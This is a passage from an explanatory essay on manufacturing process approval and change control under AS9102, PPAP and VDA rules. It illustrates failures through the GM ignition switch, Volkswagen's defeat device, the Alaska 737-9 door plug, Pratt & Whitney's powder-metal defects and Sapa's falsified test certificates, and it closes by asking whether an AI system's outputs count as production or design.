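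Fixed parameters are the settings the supplier must keep to. For the bracket's heat treatment, they include the furnace temperature, the time at that temperature and how quickly the hot metal reaches the quenching bath. For parts whose failure could endanger an aircraft, RTX's *Aerospace Supplier Quality Requirements* (2024) allows earlier approvals of a supplier's process sheets to remain valid until the supplier revises its process or documents. The approval therefore applies to a written version of the process, and a furnace record shows whether the supplier followed that version.

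Test coupons are pieces of the same material that go through the process with the parts. The heat treater puts a strip of the bracket's alloy in the furnace, and a laboratory later pulls it until it breaks. RTX accepts representative test parts for destructive sampling when lots are small or parts are expensive. A coupon is good evidence of the temperature where it lay but weaker evidence about a bracket in a cold corner of the furnace, so the supplier also needs to know how evenly the furnace heats.

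Operator qualification matters most when the result depends on someone's skill. A welder usually qualifies by making test joints, which an inspector cuts up or X-rays. The joints show what this welder can do with this method and material, but they would be poor evidence of a colleague's skill. RTX doesn't let suppliers pool welds for the same reason.

None of this measures the strength of the bracket that ships. If the temperature sensor reads too low, the furnace record can look perfect while every bracket in the batch is overheated. Testing a coupon might reveal the overheating, because the test gives evidence about the metal that doesn't depend on the sensor.

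### Measuring everything again

Routine checks cover the characteristics the supplier thought worth watching. A car supplier's control plan for the bracket might include the hole and leave out the corner radius, which was well within tolerance at approval and has no obvious reason to change. A replacement cutter with a slightly different shape could then change the radius without anyone noticing.

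A layout inspection measures all the dimensions on the drawing again during production. Under the VDA's draft, suppliers repeat it regularly, along with functional tests, and tell the customer about any deviation. The supplier and customer agree by contract on its frequency and scope, and they can treat a family of similar products together. The supplier needs these inspections because, according to the VDA, proving long-term capability is the supplier's responsibility and is not part of the customer's approval. RTX, by contrast, requires approved suppliers to monitor stability and maintain the required capability for as long as they make the part.

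Like the dimensional part of a first article inspection, a layout inspection is good at finding changes that affect every part but often misses random defects. It can also find a problem late. If the shop measures every dimension once a year and makes 200,000 brackets in that time, nearly all of them could have the wrong radius before anyone finds out.

RTX sets a tighter schedule for one use of periodic inspection. When a fixture or program controls the position of a hole and has a proven record, the supplier can check the position on one part in 100, and at least once every three months. It must also check the first part after every new set-up or program, since that is when the position is most likely to change. After a bad result, the supplier must go back through every part made since the last inspection, so a longer interval saves measuring time but leaves more parts to recover.

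## Changes that cancel an approval

Because a layout inspection can come so late, the approval rules also require a supplier that changes something to ask whether it is still running the process the customer approved. This question has no exact answer. The drill wears a little with every hole, so a strict reading would make each bracket a process change, while a loose one would let a shop replace all its machines and call the process the same. In practice, the rules list events after which somebody has to stop and decide whether it is.

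### The events on the AS9102 list

Under AS9102, the duty to have a valid first article inspection continues after the first report passes. Revision C, whose wording Sonaca NA passes on to its suppliers, requires a documented process for evaluating changes. The maker has to use it after any of these events:

| Event | Example for the bracket |
|---|---|
| Design change that affects a characteristic | The hole moves 1 mm further from the edge |
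| New manufacturing source or location | A different plating shop does the anodising |
| New process, tooling or material | The shop punches the rivet holes instead of drilling them |
| New inspection method | A camera replaces the bore gauge |
| Change to the machining program, or its transfer to another medium | Someone edits one line of the drilling program |
| Natural or man-made event that can harm the process | A forklift hits the milling machine |
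| Corrective action needed to complete an earlier inspection | The shop corrects the probe setting that misplaced the hole |
| Two years without production | The customer reorders after a long gap |

The evaluation then determines whether the shop needs a full inspection, a partial one or none. After the forklift accident, for example, the IAQG's answers for Revision B let the shop skip a new inspection if its calibration or recovery procedures show that the machine is unaffected.

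A new inspection method can also cancel an approval, because the approval rests on readings from the old one. Replacing a gauge with a camera doesn't change the hole, but if the camera reads 0.02 mm lower, the shop will start passing holes that it used to reject.

The two-year period runs from the last production operation to the actual restart, and only the characteristics that the idle time may have affected need new evidence. The program and the drawing will probably be the same, but the operator who knew to wipe the clamp between brackets may have retired. That could also happen in 23 months, so the two-year limit is a matter of convenience. The VDA's draft sets no period. Instead, customer and supplier agree in advance when the customer gets involved in a restart, depending on the process and the length of the stop.

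### From fit, form and function to the evidence

Under Revision B, a change in something like tooling or location required a new inspection only if it could "potentially affect fit, form or function". The VDA defines fit as an item's ability to connect with other items, form as its shape, size, mass and appearance, and function as the action it is designed to perform. According to the IAQG's summary of changes, Revision C replaced this test, and the maker now asks whether the change has invalidated any characteristics in the earlier inspection or produced any that the earlier results don't represent.

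The test now concerns the inspection evidence instead of how the bracket performs in use. Suppose a replacement cutter changes the bracket's corner radius from 2.9 to 3.1 mm. The new radius is still within tolerance and nothing touches that corner, so a shop working to Revision B could argue that fit, form and function were unaffected. Under Revision C, that argument isn't enough, and the shop has to check the radius again because the recorded result came from a cutter it no longer uses.

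The change also matters because the producer makes the judgment. The IAQG told users of Revision B that only people who know the product, the processes and past problems can evaluate a change, and that these people work for the producer. But a bracket shop often doesn't know what its bracket does. The drawing shows a hole but may not show the pipe, the vibration or the cable that runs beside it. The shop does know which machine cut each feature, and Revision C is mainly about that.

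The shop still has a conflict of interest when it judges whether a change matters. If it decides that the change does, it has to spend a day measuring and may ship late. If it decides otherwise, it faces no consequences unless something goes wrong. The documented evaluation process helps a little, because the customer can ask how the shop reached its decision.

### Reusing the old report

A partial inspection produces new evidence for what changed and refers to the earlier report, the baseline, for everything else. Suppose the shop moves the drilling of the pipe hole to a new machine:

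| Characteristic | Evidence after the move |
|---|---|
| Hole diameter | New measurement |
| Distance from hole to edge | New measurement |
| Rivet holes, corner radius, marking | Earlier report |
| Hardness | Earlier report and the heat treater's certificate |
| Coating thickness | Earlier report, if the new machine has no effect on the coating |

The shop can reuse a result only if the characteristic conformed in the earlier inspection and the original process still produces it. The shop enters the baseline part number, its revision and the reason for the partial inspection on Form 1, then fills in only the other forms that the change affects. The IAQG insists that nobody alter the original forms.

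The coating row is harder to judge. The shop anodises the bracket after drilling, and a new machine may use a different coolant, whose residue could spoil the oxide layer. Someone who considered only the features the new machine cuts would miss this and reuse the old coating result. The reliability of a partial inspection therefore depends on how well the shop understands which steps affect which characteristics.

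The reused evidence can also get old. After five partial inspections, the approval may depend on measurements of six brackets made over ten years, and nobody will have checked every characteristic on one bracket from today's process. The IAQG accepts a baseline from before AS9102 applied, without detailed results for each characteristic, if the maker had verified that the product conformed. A maker may always do a full inspection instead, and probably should after several partial ones.

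### Telling the customer

Under PPAP, the supplier has to tell the customer about a planned change before making it, because the approval covers only the parts and process that were submitted. In the supplier rules of the electronics company Littelfuse, for example, a signed warrant is approval "to run the parts as submitted". Littelfuse also expects suppliers to apply the same requirements to their own suppliers.

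For example, a notice from the connector maker TE Connectivity describes a second assembly line planned for Empalme, Mexico, because demand had outgrown capacity. TE scheduled the tool move for mid-August 2024, sampling at the plant for 1 September, and the first article inspection and capability study for 5 September. Validation tests were to follow, then the carmaker's approval on 15 October and the PPAP submission five days later. Although the product was meant to stay the same, TE planned new evidence for nearly everything. It also asked for confirmation of whether the change affected form, fit or function.

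The VDA's draft turns the decision into a flow chart, which a team from several departments works through before the change:

1. Is this a special case, such as certain electronic components, with its own procedure? If so, the supplier follows that procedure.
2. Does the change affect legal requirements? Does it affect fit, form, function, reliability or safety? Does it have other effects on the customer, for example on how its plant handles the part? Does it affect an approval document that the customer already has, or a contract document such as the customer's drawing? These are the knock-out questions, and one "yes" means the supplier must involve the customer.
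3. Does it alter the documented content of the process approval?
4. Is there enough evidence that the change will not affect the customer?
5. Is the risk acceptable under the supplier's own risk assessment?

On a knock-out question, "not sure", "maybe" and "don't know" all count as "yes". This is a good rule because the supplier would otherwise tend to resolve its doubts in its own favour. But it works only if someone has doubts, and an engineer who is confident but wrong will answer "no" and carry on.

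The question about documents has an exception for control plans. A revised plan doesn't count as a changed document if the customer only needed proof that a plan exists. The bracket shop could go from measuring one hole in 20 to one in 50, and its answer to this question would not require it to contact the customer, although its answer to a later one might.

When a supplier involves the customer, the two first discuss how to make the change and whether it needs a new approval. The customer should respond within two weeks. If it doesn't, the supplier asks again and sets a reasonable deadline. If that deadline also passes without a response, the supplier may approve the change internally and go ahead. If it later turns out that the change may affect the customer after all, the supplier has to involve the customer or stop.

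Without a rule like this, a customer that buys thousands of parts could block every improvement by not replying. But two unanswered messages may only mean that the engineer they were sent to has left the company, so treating silence as evidence about the part would be unsafe. For a brake component, the two sides would do better to agree on a different rule, which the draft allows.

### Ten metres, a new drill and a new operator

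Suppose the shop moves its drilling machine ten metres across the hall. The IAQG says the distance of a move "isn't a factor", and that a producer can avoid a new inspection if it has a good reason and can convince its customer. Lifting the machine may have knocked it out of level, which could shift the holes but is unlikely to change their diameter, since that depends mostly on the drill. A partial inspection of the hole positions would be reasonable. A move of 500 km could need the same measurements, plus checks of everything else that differs in the new building, such as temperature and staff.

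The control plan requires the operator to change the drill after 400 holes, so replacing a worn drill with an identical one is part of the approved process, even though a literal reading of the list would count it as a change of "tooling". If the shop measured parts from several drills during the approval run, the results already include the differences between drills, but 25 brackets made with one drill give little evidence about the next. Replacing a mould is different from replacing a drill, even if the toolmaker works from the same drawing, because the moulder rarely does it and each cavity has its own errors.

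AS9102's list doesn't mention operators. This makes sense for an automatic machine, particularly when the approval evidence came from several operators and shifts. It would be a serious gap for a welded joint, except that each welder is qualified separately. In each of these cases, it helps to ask whether the same kind of change already happened while the maker was gathering its evidence.

The hardest case is a change that the shop doesn't hear about. If the shop switches to a new heat treater, the IAQG wants a partial inspection of the processes that moved. But if its current heat treater buys a new furnace, the name on Form 2 stays the same, and the certificate may too. The shop then depends on the contract that obliges the heat treater to report the change, and on tests such as the hardness check that might reveal it. An airline whose vendor updated an AI model without renaming it would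 be in a similar position.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The supplier Delphi did tell General Motors (GM) about a change to a part, but almost nobody at GM found out. The part was the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related small cars. In this switch, a spring pushes a small plunger into a notch to hold the key in "Run". GM specified that turning the key out of that position should take a torque of 20 newton-centimetres (N·cm), plus or minus 5. If the key slips out of "Run" while someone is driving, the engine stalls and the airbags will not deploy in a crash.

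Just Auto's *US Congress to eye GM ignition switch approval process* reports that Delphi told congressional investigators GM had approved the switch although samples tested below the torque specification. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who later investigated for GM's board, found "no question" that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, knew this when he approved it in 2002, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). The switch had about 60 specifications, and a congressional aide said it was unclear how much missing one of them mattered.

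GM's later calculations suggest that it mattered a great deal. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014) considers a set of keys and fobs weighing 92 g. In a test with another GM car, hitting a pothole at 25 miles an hour produced an acceleration of 13.1 times gravity, at which those keys would pull like a weight of 1.21 kg. Depending on the position of the steering column, it takes 0.82 to 0.94 kg to turn a switch with a torque of 10 N·cm, and 1.22 to 1.42 kg to turn one at 15 N·cm. A switch at 15 N·cm, the bottom of the tolerance, would therefore just have held. Most of the original switches that Delphi tested were below 10 N·cm, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

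In October 2004, GM opened a report that the key turned too easily and might do so while the car was being driven. It closed the report without action, under a code meaning that the part met requirements. More complaints followed, and in late 2005 DeGiorgio discussed a stronger spring and a new plunger with Delphi. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) compares a switch from a 2005 car with a new replacement part. The new part had a longer plunger (12.2 mm, up from 10.6 mm) and a higher torque (17.57 N·cm, up from 9.24 N·cm). The comparison covers only one new part, however, and Gardner Business Media, citing Delphi, reports that most of the redesigned switches measured 15 N·cm or less, which is at or below the bottom of the tolerance. According to Fortune (2014), the stronger design had already been available in 2001. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on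 GM Release of Valukas Report* criticises Valukas for not investigating why GM had chosen the short plunger.

GM's slides record a completed PPAP for the new plunger and spring on 26 April 2006, so the redesigned switch went through part approval, and Fortune's statement that no paperwork accompanied the change seems too strong. However, the switch kept its old part number, and the slides list its production start date as unknown. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* puts that date after 26 June 2006.

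The effect on the cars was easy to see. GM counted these reports of stalling, airbag failure and keys turning too easily:

| Model year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 248 | 134 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fall is too steep to be explained by older cars having had more time to accumulate reports. A GM investigator noticed that the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. DeGiorgio denied it when asked in 2009, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). He later said he didn't remember authorising the change. A handful of other engineers had received emails describing the new part but apparently didn't take the information in (Insurance Journal, 2014).

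The part number had not changed and the responsible engineer denied any change, so the investigators had reason to rule out the correct explanation. One GM slide still lists the switches of all model years as mechanically the same. Between August 2011 and December 2013, GM ran several engineering studies and hired an outside consultant. In May 2012 its staff measured switches in 44 scrapped cars at a salvage yard, and the data showed a clear difference between older and newer ones. Delphi confirmed the new spring and plunger on 29 October 2013, seven and a half years after the approval. By then a plaintiff's expert had X-rayed early and late switches and found the difference.

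The shared number also made the recall larger. Garages might have fitted old switches to newer cars as spare parts, and nobody could tell which cars had them, so GM recalled every model year. It recalled 2.59 million cars in total, and PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reports at least 124 deaths linked to the switch. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. In the agreement attached to the Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect and had misled consumers, and it forfeited $900 million.

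A second person with the power to refuse might have prevented the 2002 approval. More measurement would not have, because the failing result already existed. GM had committees for changes to vehicles in production, and Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that one of them brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would notice effects on other systems. After the scandal, GM stopped letting one person order part changes alone, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*.

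Customer notification would not have been enough for the 2006 redesign, because the customer's engineer had approved the change himself. The rule that a part gets a new number when its fit, form or function changes would have exposed it. Auto Service World disagrees, arguing that manufacturers commonly track such changes by drawing revision, that a new number for every revision would cause chaos, and that a slightly stronger spring doesn't justify one. That is fair in general, but the plunger changed as well as the spring, and the new switch was much harder to turn by accident, even if it often still fell short of the specification. A revision letter could also have worked if GM had recorded which cars received which revision.

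In *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (Godown, 2014), GM told Congress that its work-order system tracked design changes and that investigators could search it at the time. It also said that GM had to approve any design change affecting fit, form or function. Neither the system nor the approval rule required anyone to mark the new switch so that a person holding it could tell it from the old one.

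## The argument for trusting an approved process, premise by premise

At GM, a changed part went unnoticed because its number stayed the same. Approvals can fail in other ways too, and these are easier to find if one writes out the reasoning behind approval as an argument:

1. Every output is a copy of one approved design.
2. The requirements are complete, and someone can check them.
3. The measurements tell good outputs from bad ones.
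4. The maker produced the sample in the same way as it makes later outputs.
5. The process stays the same, or the maker notices any change and gathers new evidence.
6. The process varies in a stable enough way for the sample to predict the rest.
7. The records are true.

Conclusion: the outputs that nobody checks conform often enough to release.

The standards don't state these premises, but most of their rules help make one of them true. For example, ballooning the drawing supports the second premise, and measurement studies support the third.

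### What each premise contributes

The first premise is why measuring one bracket provides evidence about another. If bracket 5,000 followed a different drawing, 300 good brackets would be weak evidence about it. But every copy also inherits the faults of the design. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 was part of the approved design, so every aircraft built exactly as designed had it.

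The second premise defines "good" in terms a shop can measure. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a small example of how this can fail in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), its final report on a Boeing 737-9 that lost a panel in flight. A drawing for the panel required workers to operate it once it was complete and verify that it moved smoothly. None of Boeing's installation plans for the 737 included this check. After the accident, Boeing concluded that nobody could perform it on a panel in its final installed state, decided that no aircraft needed rework, and had the check deleted. The omission seems to have been harmless, but for years nobody was checking a requirement in the drawing.

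The third premise is that the inspector's verdict matches the actual condition of the part. The weapons inspectors missed 15% of defective parts, so an approval based on their figures would have overstated the parts' quality.

The next three premises connect the parts in the sample to the parts outside it. A shop violates the fourth if it drills its sample slowly and its production parts quickly, and the fifth if it swaps a clamp at bracket 3,000 without telling anyone. The sixth can fail even if nobody at the shop changes anything. For example, if one delivery of aluminium in several hundred is bad, measuring brackets made from the good deliveries won't reveal it.

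The seventh premise matters because the customer usually sees the records but not the measurements being taken. If the records are false, the customer has no good evidence for the other premises.

Even if all seven premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. It also depends on the sample size and on what "often enough" means for the part. A sample of 300 parts without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, which might be acceptable for a cup holder but not for a brake.

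Small doubts also add up. If each of the seven premises had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 70%. This is a reason to check more than the two or three premises that are easiest to measure. The 70% is not the chance that the parts are good, because parts can be fine even when a premise is false.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

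In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

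The laboratory tests did not expose this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Which premise failed depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the car, the third premise failed. The cars tested were much like the cars sold, but the test couldn't tell a clean car from a dirty one. If the car is instead the process, and the exhaust from each journey is its output, the fourth premise failed, because the car produced the sample under different settings from the ones it used afterwards.

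The second reading is more useful because it points to the remedy. If regulators had run 10,000 laboratory tests without a failure, the 3/n rule would have put an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate in the laboratory but no limit on the failure rate on the road. Setting a limit for the road would have required on-road tests under ordinary driving conditions, which the European Union made part of the approval of new car models in 2017.

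The approval manuals deal mainly with people who treat the sample specially, like the supplier who picks out the best five brackets, because a bracket doesn't change its behavior when it is measured. Software, however, can make a product behave differently during a test.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing through about 14,800 feet when it lost a door plug, a panel of about 29 by 59 inches that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to the NTSB, the four bolts that stop the plug from moving upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free.

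The ordinary installation of the plug had gone well. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, delivered it to Boeing with all four bolts in place. At its factory in Renton, Boeing found five faulty rivets next to the plug, which the repair crew could reach only if someone opened the plug.

Boeing's rules required anyone who disturbed an installation that had already passed inspection to create a removal record, listing the steps for restoring it and the inspections needed afterward. This applies the fifth premise, that a change requires new evidence, to a single aircraft.

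On 17 September 2023, a senior manager noted that a removal record was needed before the plug could be opened. By the next morning someone had opened it without one, while the only door team member with experience of the job was on leave. On 19 September someone closed it again when nobody from the door team was on duty. The next day, an inspector cleared the area to be covered with insulation. The inspector checked the sign-offs for the documented faults, such as the rivets, but no document mentioned the plug. None of the staff who spoke to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed it.

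The rule that should have triggered the inspection ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than directions for when a record was necessary. Boeing revised it substantively 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that whenever people failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add information, so it became more and more complex. The rule was involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time.

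Boeing's workforce had also changed. In 2022 the company hired people without manufacturing experience to bring production back up, and it did not assess in advance how this might affect quality. The door team learned mostly on the job, and Boeing kept no record of who had practised which tasks. Opening a plug was rare. From 2022 to September 2023, Boeing had removal records for opened or removed plugs on only six aircraft, though the factory built at least 30 a month. Spirit's correct installations, however many there were, therefore gave almost no evidence about what would happen when someone at Boeing reopened a plug. Rework is a separate process, which is presumably why Pratt & Whitney wants its suppliers to include standard rework in their flow diagrams.

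Nobody found the problem until the panel fell off. The FAA then grounded the 737-9 until operators had inspected their plugs, an order that covered 171 aircraft. Every aircraft they inspected had its bolts. If Boeing had checked a random 50 of the 171 beforehand, it would have had a 71% chance of missing the one without bolts. With a record of the removal, an inspector would have known which plug to check.

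Boeing's planned redesign relies less on records. It adds retention devices that must be engaged before workers can fit the cabin's side panels, and lanyards that leave any removed bolt hanging in plain view. In effect, every plug is checked even if nobody remembers to request it.

The investigation also turned up a harmless change. Spirit's mechanics were using petroleum jelly on the plug's seal, although the drawing allowed dish soap. It had nothing to do with the accident, and Spirit's engineers judged that it did no damage. Still, the approved process and the actual one had drifted apart, and the difference came to light only because investigators were watching. (The jelly proved useful in the end, because lines of it mixed with dirt helped to show that the plug had been creeping upwards.)

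### Contaminated metal powder

Pratt & Whitney makes several of the fastest-spinning parts in its jet engines from metal powder. In March 2020, a turbine disc failed in an engine on a Vietnam Airlines Airbus, and the investigation found contaminated powder, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Mandates Pratt & Whitney PW1100G Checks, Reveals Potential New Issue*. AirInsight reports that the powder came from one of the company's own plants and contained microscopic iron particles. The contamination can contribute to cracks in the finished part.

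In July 2022, Pratt & Whitney identified about 2,070 suspect discs and recommended inspecting them when the engines came in for maintenance. Then a compressor rotor broke in one of its newer engines. The engine shut down and the crew aborted the take-off, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2024). The manufacturer traced this failure to a similar anomaly in the powder. It concluded that more kinds of part were at risk and that all of them could fail significantly earlier than it had previously determined, according to a second FAA directive (2024). Its first forecast about the unchecked parts had been too optimistic, even though it knew about the contamination when it made the forecast.

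Aviation Week's *Revamped PW1100G Inspection Timing Could Ground 650 A320neos In Early 2024* (2023) reported that some 3,000 engines might contain defective parts and that the checks could ground 650 aircraft at the same time. RTX, the parent company, expected its pre-tax profits to fall by $3 billion to $3.5 billion as a result, according to Reuters. AirInsight puts the gross cost at $6 billion to $7 billion.

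Reuters describes the condition as rare, and a defect that is both rare and concentrated in certain batches is about the hardest kind to catch by sampling. Suppose one powder lot in 50 is contaminated, and the maker cuts up 20 discs from a single lot to examine the metal. There is a 98% chance that all 20 discs came from clean powder. The 3/n rule would give a limit of 15% on the failure rate for that lot, but the maker would learn almost nothing about the other lots. It would learn more by examining one disc from each of 20 lots, although it would still miss the contamination about two times in three.

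The defect also takes time to show. Pratt & Whitney began making the affected parts in late 2015, and the failure that exposed the problem came more than four years later. Good service during those years would have been misleading, because the discs hadn't yet flown enough for the cracks to cause a failure.

One could blame the fifth premise instead of the sixth. The FAA excludes parts made from powder produced before November 2015 or after September 2021 from the affected group, which suggests that something in powder production changed, and later changed back or improved. If someone had noticed the first change, the usual rules would have called for new evidence. But anyone measuring finished discs would have seen what looked like a stable process with very rare bad results, or none.

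The company's records let it match serial numbers to powder production dates, so the FAA could exempt specific parts from the inspections. GM couldn't do the same for cars with the new ignition switch.

### Sapa's certificates

Sapa Profiles, a company in Oregon, made aluminium extrusions, long pieces forced through a shaped opening. Customers wanted evidence that the extrusions were strong, so its laboratory stretched samples until they broke and certified the results. From 1996 to 2015, the company's staff changed failing results into passing ones. According to the Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, a plant manager led a scheme until about 2006 to alter the numbers by hand before they went onto the certificates. From about 2002, the supervisor of the testing laboratory had results changed in the computer system. He also told staff to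 run the testing machines too fast or cut the samples wrongly.

According to an earlier Justice Department release, the supervisor admitted altering results when the shipping department wanted to rush an order, because on-time delivery helped him and other employees earn bonuses. The company counted more than 4,000 alterations by him and his technicians, on metal that sold for over $6.8 million. It had sent false certificates to hundreds of customers.

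Some of the metal went into NASA's Taurus XL rockets. In 2009 and 2011, the nose cones of two of these rockets failed to separate, and NASA lost the science satellites they carried, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory. The first public summaries gave no technical root cause, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. After a further investigation that took several years, NASA blamed faulty material from Sapa, which had supplied extrusions with false certificates for the joint that was supposed to break and release the nose cone. NASA estimates that the failures cost it $700 million, according to Fortune (2019), roughly 100 times the value of the sales that depended on the supervisor's altered results.

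Sapa admits the falsification but disputes that its metal caused the launch failures, and no court has decided the question. The case against the seventh premise doesn't depend on the answer, because customers relied for 19 years on certificates that did not reflect the tests.

More paperwork from the same laboratory would not have helped. A customer who asked for a control chart of tensile strength would have received a chart of altered numbers, probably a reassuringly stable one. Even a small amount of independent testing could have helped. Suppose one certificate in 50 covered up a failing result, and a customer had its own laboratory retest ten randomly chosen lots a year. Over 19 years, the chance of retesting at least one bad lot would have been about 98%. The retest might still have passed metal that was only slightly too weak, and a customer who bought two lots a year couldn't have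 done this alone. But customers have many chances to discover a long-running fraud if they check something other than the certificates.

NASA said in a statement quoted by Fortune that it does its own testing but can't retest every component. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out retesting a few. After the fraud came out, Sapa's remedies included equipment that automates the tensile tests, which leaves fewer opportunities for someone to change a result before it goes on the certificate.

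Records can also be wrong without dishonesty. While preparing its directive on the powder metal parts, the FAA published a proposal with the wrong deadlines for some turbine discs, which would have left them in service much too long. Pratt & Whitney noticed the error, and the FAA withdrew the proposal and issued a corrected one.

### Certifying aircraft one at a time

When regulators stop trusting a manufacturer, they can take back decisions they had delegated to it. In the United States, each new aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate at the end of production, confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA can let a manufacturer issue these certificates through a unit inside the company that represents the FAA. It stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019, as the aircraft was returning to service after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality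 problems (FAA, 2025).

The measure fits the 787 better than the MAX, because having someone else examine each aircraft makes sense when production is unreliable. The fault in the MAX's flight-control software was in the design, so comparing each aircraft with that design would not have revealed it. An independent signature could still be worthwhile after the crashes, because the FAA had less reason to take Boeing's word on other matters.

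The door plug shows a limit of this approach. The 737-9 is a version of the MAX, so by the FAA's dates, Boeing did not have the authority to certify the Alaska Airlines aircraft when it was delivered in autumn 2023. Only the FAA could make that decision, and the aircraft still left without the plug's bolts. By the end of production, insulation covered the place where they should have been. An inspector at that stage can find a fault only if it is still visible or a record points to it, and in this case there was no record.

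The FAA returned part of the authority on 29 September 2025. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Since 20 July 2026, the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue them for all aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explains that it saw "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months. It continues to inspect and audit the factories, and said in a later statement (FAA, 2026) that its inspectors would stay on site.

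Alternating weeks are a sensible way to make this comparison. The factory, staff and mix of aircraft hardly change from one week to the next, so a difference in findings would probably come from who was issuing the certificates. But similar findings don't show that either side found everything, because both could have missed the same hidden fault. The announcement also gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

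Boeing knew about the trial, too, so the trial's results are evidence of how Boeing issues certificates while the FAA is watching closely. This raises the fourth premise again. Keeping inspectors in the factories helps because later conditions will then resemble those of the trial.

The FAA says that handing over the certificates lets its inspectors spend more time on critical assembly stages and on finding risks earlier in production. This is a good argument after the door plug failure, because an inspector can check the bolts in a minute as the plug is being closed, but would have to take part of the finished cabin apart to check them later.

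### What would count in approval's favour

These cases are well known because they were expensive or dangerous, so they are very weak evidence of how often approved processes fail. For example, Sapa's laboratory altered results more than 4,000 times, but without the total number of tests, nobody can tell whether that was one result in ten or one in 1,000.

Process approval should also be compared with inspecting every item, which would not have prevented all of these failures. Testing every Volkswagen in the laboratory would have produced millions of passes. Ordinary measurements would not have shown microscopic particles inside a turbine disc. The directive calls for ultrasonic inspection for cracks and also requires early replacement of the affected parts, so a clean scan was evidently not enough. Tensile tests destroy the sample, so Sapa's customers could not have tested every piece. The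 door plug is the exception, because someone who looked at every plug just before the insulation went on would have seen the empty bolt holes.

Approving a process doesn't justify much trust in the result if workers can depart from the process without anyone noticing. A defender of approval could correctly say that the approved process for the door plug worked, since Spirit installed the bolts and the failure began when somebody at Boeing departed from the written procedure. This helps the defense only a little, because the airline still receives the faulty aircraft.

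To show that approval lowers defects, a study would have to compare similar parts made with and without it. The failure rate of approved parts alone could mislead in either direction. Customers demand the most evidence for difficult and dangerous parts, so approved parts might fail more often than others even if approval helps. But good suppliers probably get through approval more easily, and their parts would have been better without it. Defects in unchecked parts also tend to go unnoticed until something breaks, so inspectors would have to check a random sample of the released parts without knowing which ones had gone through approval.

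The study would also have to be large. If approval cut the share of bad brackets from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, researchers would need to check, without errors, about 47,000 brackets made with approval and 47,000 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more brackets if defects came in batches, as with the powder. A single large failure could do more harm than the ordinary defects combined, so the study would have to measure harm as well as count bad parts.

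The FAA's alternating weeks come closest to such a study, but they compared two parties issuing certificates for the same production system and did not test what happens without approval. The 737-9 inspections found the bolts in place on all 169 other aircraft that operators could inspect, which is good evidence that the ordinary installation was reliable. But the inspections can't show how much of that reliability came from approval and how much from mechanics who would have fitted the bolts anyway.

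## Whether generating an output is production or design

The first premise behind approval is that every output is a copy of one approved design. This holds for a press that stamps brackets, but it is doubtful for the airline's AI system, which summarises a different report each time. If each summary is a new design, reading 300 of them is like measuring 300 brackets of different designs, and the case for releasing the 301st unread is weak. The car industry has faced a similar question about software, which people write once and then copy many times.

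### Writing the code and copying it

In its 2026 draft, the VDA does not count software development as a production process. Producing software means transferring the finished program and its data to the place where they will run. If a supplier develops brake software and loads it onto 200,000 control units, only the loading is production.

Production in this sense is easy to control. The factory can compare each copy with the original using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. So nearly all the faults that matter are in the design, and every copy has them, as happened with the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

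Customers in the car industry still want to approve software before they accept it. For software sold as a separate product, the VDA drops the dimensions, materials and capacity tests and asks for six software items along with the general report. One is a list of known errors, which the supplier must always submit. The customer accepts that the software may ship with faults but wants to know which ones the supplier has found.

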